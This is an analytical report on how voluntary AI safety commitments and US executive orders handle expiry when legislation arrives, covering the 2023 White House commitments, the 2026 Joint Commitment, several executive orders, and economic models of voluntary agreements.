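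The accord sets out four steps but gives no dates for them. In December the companies agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for AI, which an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines, which fit the four steps as follows:

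1. Internal controls, to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially where cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons are concerned, and to keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Each company is to announce a roadmap and timeline for these by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The deadline for forming it is December 31, 2026.
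3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls. The deadline for hiring one is also December 31, 2026.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and receive the reports. Companies "aim" to hold a committee meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027.

Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies also write those standards themselves, which bears out an earlier complaint by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

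The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, summarizes the four steps, quotes a few sentences, and mentions no expiry clause. The passage on legislation reads: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In the next sentence, the companies commit to the four steps regardless of "whether this is required of companies".

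That second sentence is close to the opposite of an expiry clause. It is presumably meant mainly to reassure people that the companies will act without a law, but read literally, it also applies if a law passes. If Congress required outside audits but no board committee, the companies could not cite the text to justify disbanding the committee. The same law could end a matching promise under the 2023 White House wording.

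However, a lasting promise is only as useful as its content, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The sentence also doesn't stop a company from withdrawing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

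Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation. That fairly describes its place in American policy, but no signatory committed to seeking a law. In 2023 the White House said it would go to Congress. In 2026, Duball reports, the president still opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", which could mean the start of legislation or of more accords.

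Congress has since become more active. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None of the bills would simply codify the accord, whose four steps concern how companies supervise themselves. If a law of this kind passed, it could be unclear whether "these steps" had been codified, but nothing in the accord depends on the answer.

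### What people can expect from each wording

The table compares all six instruments on the five parts of a sunset clause. A dash means the part doesn't apply because the instrument's text has no provision for ending it.

| Instrument | Trigger | Scope test | Who decides | Whole or part | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Regulations come into force | Substantially the same issues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
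| Canada's code, 2023 | None; written "in advance of" rules under AIDA | None | – | – | The whole code, after the bill died |
| EU AI Pact, 2024 | None stated; in practice, the Act's own dates | None needed | EU lawmakers, by setting the dates | Pledge by pledge | The Act's duties |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A harmonised standard is published | How far the standard covers each duty | The Commission and its AI Office, on the best reading | Duty by duty, on the best reading | The Act's duties |
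| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None | – | – | Every commitment |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | None; a law "may make sense" | None | – | – | All four steps, whether or not a law requires them |

A sunset clause entitles a company to drop its voluntary commitment when legislation passes. It also gives the public reason to expect legislation, and if none passes, people may reasonably go on treating the commitment as temporary.

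Canada's code and the 2026 accord both mention a possible law, but neither releases its signatories from their commitments if one passes. A law was much more likely in Canada, where the government had a bill before Parliament, than it is under the accord, whose signatories say only that codifying the steps may make sense. Yet the Canadian bill failed and the code continued, and the accord could easily continue without a law too. The main danger of this wording is that people may think a law is planned when it is only hoped for, and stop pressing for it.

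A company could treat the Seoul commitments as permanent, or as belonging to a series of summits that has since moved on to other subjects. No future event would oblige the company to say which view it takes, so the public would have to infer it from the company's actions.

The differences matter most where the promises overlap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all three sets of commitments, from 2023, 2024 and 2026. If Congress passed a law on testing frontier models, their 2023 promise to bring in outside red-teamers would probably end, but they would still have promised outside red-teaming at Seoul in 2024 and an outside auditor in the 2026 accord. Neither later agreement repeats their 2023 promise to report publicly on fairness and bias, so a federal law on public reports that ignored bias could end that promise without replacing it.

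## Executive orders that stand in until Congress acts

Until Congress passes a law, a US president can issue an executive order instead of relying on companies' voluntary commitments. The order can bind companies and carry penalties if it rests on a power that Congress has already granted. But the next president can revoke it on the first day in office, regardless of when it is set to expire.

### What a president can do without a new law

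The president runs the executive branch, so he can tell agencies what to study, which lawsuits to bring first and how to use AI in their own work. Requiring something of a private company is harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest where Congress has authorized the action, weakest where Congress has opposed it, and uncertain where Congress has done neither. Congress has neither authorized nor opposed presidential action on most questions about advanced AI.

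Presidents therefore look for older statutes that they can apply to AI. President Biden used at least two in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defense, to get reports from American developers. He also used emergency powers that Congress had already given presidents to set record-keeping rules for foreign customers of American cloud-computing companies. His message to Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, explains that these rules responded to a "continuing national emergency" over malicious activity online. They would cover foreigners who rented American computing power to train large AI models with abilities useful for such activity.

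An executive order can't appropriate money or, by itself, displace state law. Recent AI orders also end with a standard disclaimer that they create no rights enforceable against the government in court. People can still sue over what an agency does under an order. But if a president describes an order as temporary and then keeps it in force after Congress has legislated, the disclaimer makes it very hard to sue on the ground that the order should have ended.

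### The reporting thresholds in Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and their red-teaming results. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report the cluster and its total computing power.

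The Commerce Department was to define which models and clusters the duty covered. Until it did so, the order applied the duty to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

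The first reporting threshold was high for its time. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about a fifth as much computation. But companies also had to report planned training, so the requirement could apply to a developer well before it had a model of that size.

This is a conditional expiry clause, but an agency's decision, not a law, would end the interim thresholds. The order set no deadline for that decision, and the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order's tasks lists its timing as "unspecified". The missing deadline was less of a problem because the interim numbers were usable as they stood. Even if the Commerce Department took years to define better ones, companies would still know whether they had to report. Canada's voluntary code, by contrast, pointed to regulations that nobody had yet written.

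The Defense Production Act gave the duty to report some force. It lets the government demand information from companies for purposes of national defense. A company that willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and its officers can face up to a year in prison. The fine would not deter a large AI company, though the threat of prosecution might. The duty could end if a president revoked the order or if Congress let the Act's power to demand information expire on September 30, 2025, the date set by its last renewal.

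By the end of January 2024, the White House had reported that the Commerce Department was using the Act to collect this information. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly notices from companies carrying out, or planning within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations. The proposal kept the capacity threshold for clusters but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. A final version would have ended the interim thresholds by defining the technical conditions.

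The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Republican platform that year had promised to repeal the order. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office.

### What the revocation ended and what it left

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The order's interim thresholds were set to expire when the Commerce Department replaced them, but it had not done so, and they ended with the order instead.

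Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything agencies have done under it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with this policy. If officials could not finish immediately, they had to give "all available exemptions" until they could (Counsel Stack).

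Acting faster would not have let the Commerce Department make the reporting duty secure. A final rule would have outlasted the revocation of the executive order for a while, because the department would have had to repeal it separately, but the department could probably have exempted companies in the meantime. A final rule in December 2024 might have kept the duty in place for a few more months, or forced the new administration to explain why it was dropping it.

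Some of what agencies had set up survived. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release. Because the companies had made these agreements directly with NIST, the testing did not depend on the reporting duty. The administration kept the NIST unit that ran the tests and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Voluntary testing therefore outlived compulsory reporting, but it was at best a partial substitute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not make test results public or include every frontier developer.

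Rules for the government's own use of AI survived in altered form. Biden's budget office had issued a memorandum requiring agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of the systems they used. Trump's budget office replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the officers and many of the safeguards. A 2020 statute required the office to give agencies guidance on AI, so the new administration could rewrite the guidance but not drop it, whereas no statute required AI developers to report their training runs.

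The threshold of 10^26 operations also outlived the order, since California uses it in SB 53.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 comes closest to being an explicit stopgap for a statute. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" and requires it to act against the most burdensome state laws until "such a national standard exists".

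That sentence explains why Trump issued the order but doesn't limit how long the order lasts. It is in the section on the order's purpose, and the sections that give agencies instructions don't repeat it. No clause ends the order when Congress passes a law. If a national standard became law, each instruction would remain in effect until the president withdrew it or the agency finished the job.

The word "such" also matters because it refers to the standard in the preceding paragraph, which must forbid conflicting state laws and place only a light burden on companies. If Congress passed a demanding law on testing frontier models and allowed the states to go further, the law would be a national standard in the ordinary sense, but not the kind the order describes. The president could then reasonably claim that the reason for the order still held.

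Because an executive order can't preempt state law, Trump had to use other means. His order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list were to lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. The order also told other agencies to consider making grants only to states that didn't pass such laws or that agreed not to enforce the ones they had.

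These grant agreements are the only part of the order with a built-in end. A state would promise not to enforce its law while it received the money. A state with a three-year grant might still be bound after a federal law had passed, even if that law allowed the state to enforce its own rules. If the grant ran out before Congress acted, the state could resume enforcement with no national standard in place.

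The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If adopted, the standard would be a binding federal regulation on a subject covered by the 2023 White House commitments. Even on the narrow reading, under which only federal rules count, it could end the companies' promise to publish reports on their models. It might do so without satisfying the December order, which calls for Congress to set the national standard. The commission may not have the power to regulate AI models, so a court might strike down the standard after companies had relied on it.

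Biden's order imposed duties on companies while the government worked out better ones. The December order instead challenges existing duties on the ground that a federal law should replace them. If the litigation succeeds and Congress passes no replacement, companies will have fewer obligations than before.

The order did at least require two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a replacement. The recommendation could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. According to EY, the administration released its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, and two House members, one from each party, later published a discussion draft of more than 250 pages. The draft would require outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers, among other duties. As of early December 2026, Congress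 had not passed a national standard.

### Voluntary review before release

Trump's next major order on AI safety, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is not framed as temporary. Signed on June 2, 2026, it directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to a "covered frontier model". The order defines that term only by hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests.

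The order's review window lasts at most 30 days and comes before a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't set a further waiting period between sharing with those partners and releasing the model to the public, though news coverage often describes the scheme as a 30-day review before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days.

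Tech Policy Press also describes the order as explicitly forbidding mandatory licensing, which overstates it. The relevant paragraph provides that nothing in the section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore can't base a licensing scheme on this section, but the paragraph doesn't stop it from using another power or stop Congress from requiring licensing. Although the order made review voluntary, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

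The order has no expiry term, doesn't mention a future statute to replace it, and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse it must form under the order. The Service says the scheme could also fall short if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is not long enough to find the problems. It leaves Congress to decide whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing.

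#### The unpublished framework

The details the order left out were due within 60 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the framework was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House still had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

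The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The public also could not check whether the framework expires or whether a law would replace it. The expiry sentence in the 2023 White House commitments is public, so people can at least argue about it. A company could leave this framework, or the government could end it, without anyone outside knowing whether its terms allowed that.

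#### The September order on terminology

Executive Order 14434, issued on September 29, 2026, the same day as the Joint Commitment, renamed AI "super intelligence". It imposes no safety duties on developers, and two detailed accounts of it, one by a law firm and one by a news site, mention no expiry term. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, and that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

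However, the order anticipates a change in the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current one. If Congress adopted a narrower definition and used it in a safety law, that law might cover fewer systems than the companies' earlier promises about "AI". Anyone applying a scope test would then have to compare the definitions as well as the duties.

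The administration showed little sign that day of planning to make voluntary measures binding. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### An order that Congress did take over

Congress has replaced one of these temporary measures, on American investment in Chinese technology, with a statute. In August 2023, less than three months before his main AI order, Biden signed Executive Order 14105 to address investments that might help China develop advanced chips, quantum technology or AI for military and intelligence purposes. He declared a national emergency, which let him restrict these investments under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Such a declaration lapses unless the president renews it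 every year.

The Treasury Department issued its final rules in October 2024, and they took effect on January 2, 2025. The rules prohibit some investments and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, the treatment of an investment depends partly on the computing power used to train the model. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if it is trained mainly on biological sequence data. They must report investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10^23. Other tests depend on intended use. For example, the rules ban investments in AI for military purposes or mass surveillance.

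Congress began trying to legislate on the subject before Biden issued his order. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require notice of certain investments, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the House. A broader version went into a spending bill in December 2024, and congressional leaders removed it when they cut the bill down a few days later. The order had no clause ending it on a set date or after a failed vote, so the Treasury's rules could still take effect in January.

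Trump left the order in place when he returned to office. On the day he revoked Executive Order 14110, he asked the Treasury to review whether the investment order needed changing or replacing, and a month later he announced he was considering wider restrictions. Congress later included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act in the annual defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

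The new statute covers more technologies and countries than the order did. It adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and it includes countries such as Russia and Iran, whereas the order covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

The existing rules continue until the new ones are issued. An investor who had to notify the Treasury of a deal on December 17, 2025 still had to do so on December 19, even though Congress had passed the replacement. If the old rules had ended when Trump signed the act, no rules might have applied for well over a year, although Congress had decided that the restrictions should be stronger. The 2023 White House commitments have no comparable arrangement for a statute that needs further rules before it can be applied.

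### Why one handover worked

The expiry wording doesn't explain the difference. Biden's reporting thresholds were meant to last until a specified replacement took effect, but they ended early because a president can revoke a predecessor's order at any time. Congress replaced Biden's investment order with a statute, although the order had no clause providing for one.

The Treasury succeeded partly because it finished its rules in time, while the Commerce Department only proposed its own. Finished rules gave companies a system they could follow and gave Congress a working program to build on. But the Treasury's success also depended on Trump leaving in place Biden's order and the emergency it declared. If Trump had ended the emergency and revoked the order in January 2025, the rules would have lost their legal basis less than three weeks after taking effect.

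The next president's attitude seems to have mattered more. Both parties wanted to limit American support for Chinese military technology, as the Senate's 2023 vote had shown, and Trump kept the investment order long enough for Congress to finish legislating, which took more than two years. The parties had no such agreement on reporting by American AI developers. Executive Order 14110, which required that reporting and which the Republican platform had targeted, lasted less than fifteen months.

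Lawmakers also improved the investment law's chances by attaching it to the defense act, which was very likely to pass because Congress passes one every year. An AI safety bill could be attached the same way, but it would still need enough agreement for negotiators to keep it in. Negotiators dropped the investment provision from the defense bill for fiscal 2024.

Two cases can't establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, including the burden each placed on American companies. Still, the voluntary review created in June 2026 seems poorly suited to this kind of handover. It imposes no duty on developers that Congress could continue, and its framework is unpublished, which makes it hard to write into a statute. It does have the support of the president who created it, who stays in office until January 2029.

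## Why governments and companies agree to expiry

Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* gives reasons for signing the 2023 White House commitments but doesn't mention that they expire. The case for expiry has to come mostly from the text of the commitments and from people who defend voluntary commitments in general.

### The case for letting a promise end

One argument for expiry is that the legislature should have the last word. The White House arranged the commitments with the companies without a vote in Congress. The July text, which OpenAI republished, describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". If Congress later balances safety and cost differently, its decision should presumably replace the earlier agreement.

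But this shows only that a promise should give way when it conflicts with a law. Such conflicts are rare, because companies may usually do more than the law requires. For example, a statute that requires confidential test reports doesn't stop a company from publishing reports of its own. The argument is stronger if Congress considered the extra duty and rejected it for a good reason, such as the risk that publication would help attackers.

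Expiry also avoids duplicate work. A company bound by both a voluntary commitment and a law might have to test the same model twice, on different schedules and for different readers. How much work this wastes depends on how much the two differ. The company can run a shared test once and use the results for both, but a test that only the commitment requires may provide a protection that the law left out.

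Supporters of voluntary commitments also argue that experience with them can inform the law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, considers it crucial to show that a practice works voluntarily before writing it into law. He gives the example of early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later built on them. He warns that skipping this step can go wrong, as with the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. When the first companies signed in 2023, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws.

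This is a good reason to start with promises but a weak reason to end them when a law arrives, because a company that kept doing more than the law required would be testing what the next version might require. Lawmakers also learn little from promises if they can't see the results. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) asked for deadlines, independent audits and a larger role for outside groups, partly because the results would then be a more credible starting point for legislation. They are among the few early commentators to discuss the expiry sentence, which they found understandable, but they warned that an American law "may be a long time coming".

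A government may agree to expiry for the simpler reason that it can't pass a law. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who suspected that the White House had turned to the companies because Congress was split. Similarly, most voluntary environmental programs deal with pollutants that governments have not yet regulated and might struggle to get legal authority to regulate, according to Resources (2007). *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that such programs may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A government that can't pass a law has little to offer companies in return for signing, and it gives up nothing by agreeing to an expiry clause.

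### Why a company might sign only with expiry

The remaining argument is that companies sign more readily if the promise expires. Suppose complying with a law would cost a firm 10, keeping a promise would cost it 3, and signing would lower the chance of a law from 50% to 25%. For simplicity, the law passes either immediately or never.

| Choice | Cost if no law passes | Cost if a law passes | Average cost |
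|---|---|---|---|
| Don't sign | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Sign with expiry | 3 | 10 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75 |
| Sign without expiry | 3 | 13 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 13 = 5.5 |

The firm signs only if the promise expires. The expiry clause also lets the government ask for more, because with these probabilities the firm would accept a promise costing up to 3.33 if it expires, but only up to 2.5 if it is permanent.

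This result depends on the promise's cost being added to the law's. If the law requires everything the firm has promised, a permanent promise costs nothing extra once the law passes, and the average cost is 4.75 with or without an expiry clause. If a share *k* of the promise's cost is added to the law's, signing without expiry costs 4.75 + 0.75*k* on average, which is less than 5 when *k* is below one third. So the clause changes the firm's decision only when more than a third of the promised work goes beyond the law. This is a problem for the argument about duplicate work, because the firm needs the clause most when the promise and the law overlap least.

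The firm also signs only because signing makes a law less likely. If the chance stayed at 50%, signing with expiry would cost 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, which is more than not signing. In general, let the promise cost *c*, the law cost *L*, and the chance of a law be *p* without the promise and *q* with it. Signing with expiry is cheaper when:

(1 − *q*)*c* < (*p* − *q*)*L*

The left side is positive whenever the promise costs something and the law isn't certain, so *p* has to be larger than *q*. With the figures above, the chance of a law must fall from 50% to below about 29% for the firm to sign, compared with below 20% without the expiry clause. A government that wants both a promise and a law therefore has some reason to prefer expiry, since the firm will sign for a smaller reduction in the chance of a law.

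Real companies have other motives. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, separate political reasons for voluntary action from market ones, such as attracting customers, workers or investors. The White House text describes thorough red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". If that's right, the commercial benefits of red-teaming cover its cost, and a company might sign even if doing so had no effect on Congress. Signing could also reduce what a future law would cost the company, without making the law less likely. If the chance of a law stayed at 50% but its cost fell from 10 to 6, signing with expiry would cost 4.5 on average, so the firm would again sign.

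The public may not gain from this arrangement. If each measure does as much good as it costs the firm, the average benefit is 5 without the promise and 4.75 with it, so the public loses what the firm saves. Both sides can gain only if the promise does more good for its cost than the law does, which is plausible because companies can start with the cheapest precautions. If the promise did half as much good as the law, the average benefit of signing with expiry would be 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25.

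### The critics' case

In the example, signing is worthwhile because it lowers the chance of a law, and critics of voluntary commitments object to that. Axios reported in July 2023 that, in attempts to regulate social media over the previous eight years or so, lawmakers would propose a bill, technology companies would quickly offer a new promise, and the bill would die. The cases included bills on online political advertising, privacy and content moderation. Senator Amy Klobuchar had fought for one of them, the Honest Ads Act, before the platforms introduced their own transparency measures.

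Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) quotes a similar complaint from James Steyer, founder of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge "to act responsibly and support strong regulations". In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank welcomed the commitments as a valuable first step but said they must lead to binding regulation.

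Critics also worry that signatories will lobby over the law that replaces their promises. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". An expiry clause adds to their incentive to shape the law. Suppose Congress considers a weak law on the same issues that would cost a signatory less than keeping its promise. If the promise expires when the law passes, the company saves the difference and should support the bill. If the promise is permanent, the law saves it nothing and may cost it more.

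A signatory with an expiry clause has reason to oppose a strict law and support a weak one, as long as the weak one is broad enough to end its promise. This makes a company's public support for regulation hard to interpret, because the company may sincerely want binding rules or may see a weak law as an easy way out of its promise.

### Models of promises made under threat

Economists have studied similar bargains in environmental policy, where a firm agrees to pollute less because it expects a law if it doesn't. The pollution models below help show when a promise that expires once a law passes might benefit the public, although none of them includes such a promise.

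#### A fixed chance of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) is the starting point for much of this work. In it, a regulator bargains with a single firm, or with a representative of its industry, over how much pollution to cut. If they fail to agree, a law follows with a fixed probability below 1. The underlying assumption, according to *On Coordination of Abatement* (de Vries, 2011), is that both sides can gain by avoiding legislation.

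The firm will accept any promise that costs no more than the law's cost multiplied by the probability that it passes. If the law would cost the firm 10, the firm will accept a promise costing up to 5 when the law has a 50% chance of passing, but only up to 2 when the chance is 20%. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found in a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that with one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that a more likely law generally leads to a stricter agreement. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may reach the level that is best for society.

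Here the agreement replaces the law, so the firm's promise completely removes the threat of legislation. The White House offered less because it said it would keep seeking legislation. That helps explain why the firm in the example would accept a promise only if it cost no more than 3.33, rather than 5.

Segerson and Miceli also found that agreements are harder to reach with several firms, because each prefers to let the others pay. The same problem applies to AI. If the White House commitments made a federal law less likely, a company that never signed them, such as xAI, would benefit as much as the signatories.

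#### Heading off a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, replace the fixed probability with a political contest. The model has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and can't reverse the decision.
2. Consumers decide whether to pay the cost of informing themselves and organizing. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a required cut.
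3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

Firms can head off a consumer campaign by cutting pollution just enough that consumers no longer find the campaign worth its cost. If organizing is very expensive, firms don't make these cuts, because consumers wouldn't campaign anyway. If organizing is very cheap, preventing a campaign may cost firms more than fighting it. Voluntary cuts are most likely when the cost of organizing is between these extremes.

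Consumers can also gain when firms head off a law. If firms cut pollution voluntarily and consumers still campaign, the government requires a smaller further cut, but the total cut is larger than it would have been without the voluntary one. A campaign would therefore leave consumers better off than before, so if they still prefer to stay out, they must be better off too. This holds only if lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

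The result that consumers gain also depends on the voluntary cut in pollution being permanent, for instance because a firm has built a cleaner process into its factory. AI companies can stop most of what they promised in 2023 without rebuilding anything. If campaigners disband because of a promise and the company then drops it, they have to organize again, and the result doesn't hold.

In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether firms pollute less when the threat of regulation is greater. They compared American states' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. States where more people belonged to two large environmental groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. The researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution also affects membership, but membership is an indirect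 measure of how likely a law is.

#### A regulator who can give up

The example assumed that signing cuts the chance of a law in half. Fleckinger and Glachant offer a reason why voluntary action might reduce it. In their model the firm first cuts some pollution on its own, then negotiates with the regulator, and if they can't agree the regulator asks the legislature for a law. The regulator can raise the probability *p* of getting one, but the effort costs γ(*p*). Society's benefit is *U*(*q*\*) under the law and *U*(*r*) under what the firm has already done. The regulator keeps pushing until:

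γ′(*p*) = *U*(*q*\*) − *U*(*r*)

The left side is the extra effort it takes to make a law slightly more likely, and the right side is what the law would add. As the firm does more on its own, the law adds less, so the regulator puts in less effort and *p* falls.

The firm's early action improves welfare if the regulator's only option is legislation, but reduces it if the regulator then negotiates an agreement, because the early action has weakened the threat of legislation that would have made the agreement strict. Fleckinger and Glachant found that the effect on welfare disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing.

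This sequence resembles 2023 in some ways. Several AI companies had tested their models and published policies before they went to the White House, which could have made a strict agreement seem less urgent. But the administration had limited influence over Congress, so its effort probably affected the chance of a law less than the regulator's effort does in the model.

#### Promises nobody can enforce

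Most of these models assume that firms keep their agreements. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops this assumption. The regulator can punish a broken promise only by asking for a law later, and the firm can weaken that law by contributing to a legislator's campaign. The firm keeps its promise only if:

*C*(*B*) ≤ δ[*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)]

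Here *C*(*B*) is the cost of keeping the promise, *C*(*L*) the cost of the later law, *x*(*L*) the campaign contribution, and δ the weight the firm gives a future cost relative to the same cost today. If the law and the contribution together cost 10, the firm keeps a promise costing 3 as long as δ is at least 0.3. A firm that cares less about the future may sign with no intention of complying, to delay the law.

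This calculation assumes that Congress is certain to punish a broken promise by passing the law. If the chance were only one in four, the expected punishment would be at most 2.5, and even a very patient firm would break a promise that costs 3 to keep.

In the model, lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. In the 2004 version, agreements do better than legislation when lobbying has little influence and the firm is patient, or when lobbying has a lot of influence and the firm is impatient. The published version, Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), found that agreements can do better when lobbying is very effective and both the firm and the regulator are patient. Because the conclusions changed between versions, neither gives much confidence about AI companies in particular.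 Both versions support using such agreements selectively.

### Safety promises in a race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model AI companies directly. They use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players tend to copy strategies that have earned others more. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*, but may lose everything in a disaster.

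If *s* is 1.5, developers do what is better for them as a group when the chance of disaster is below about 33%, where they take the risk, or above about 78%, where they act safely. Between these values, safety would be better for the group, but developers tend to copy the unsafe strategy.

The researchers then let developers promise each other to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If a developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never promised faces no penalty.

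In simulations with 100 developers, openly unsafe ones dominated at low risk. At intermediate risk, the most common strategy was to promise to be safe, keep the promise and punish those who broke theirs. At higher risk, developers were safe without promising anything. Punishing all unsafe behavior, rather than only broken promises, could discourage risk-taking even at low risk, when the group would have done better by taking risks. If punishment was too weak, some developers promised to be safe and broke the promise.

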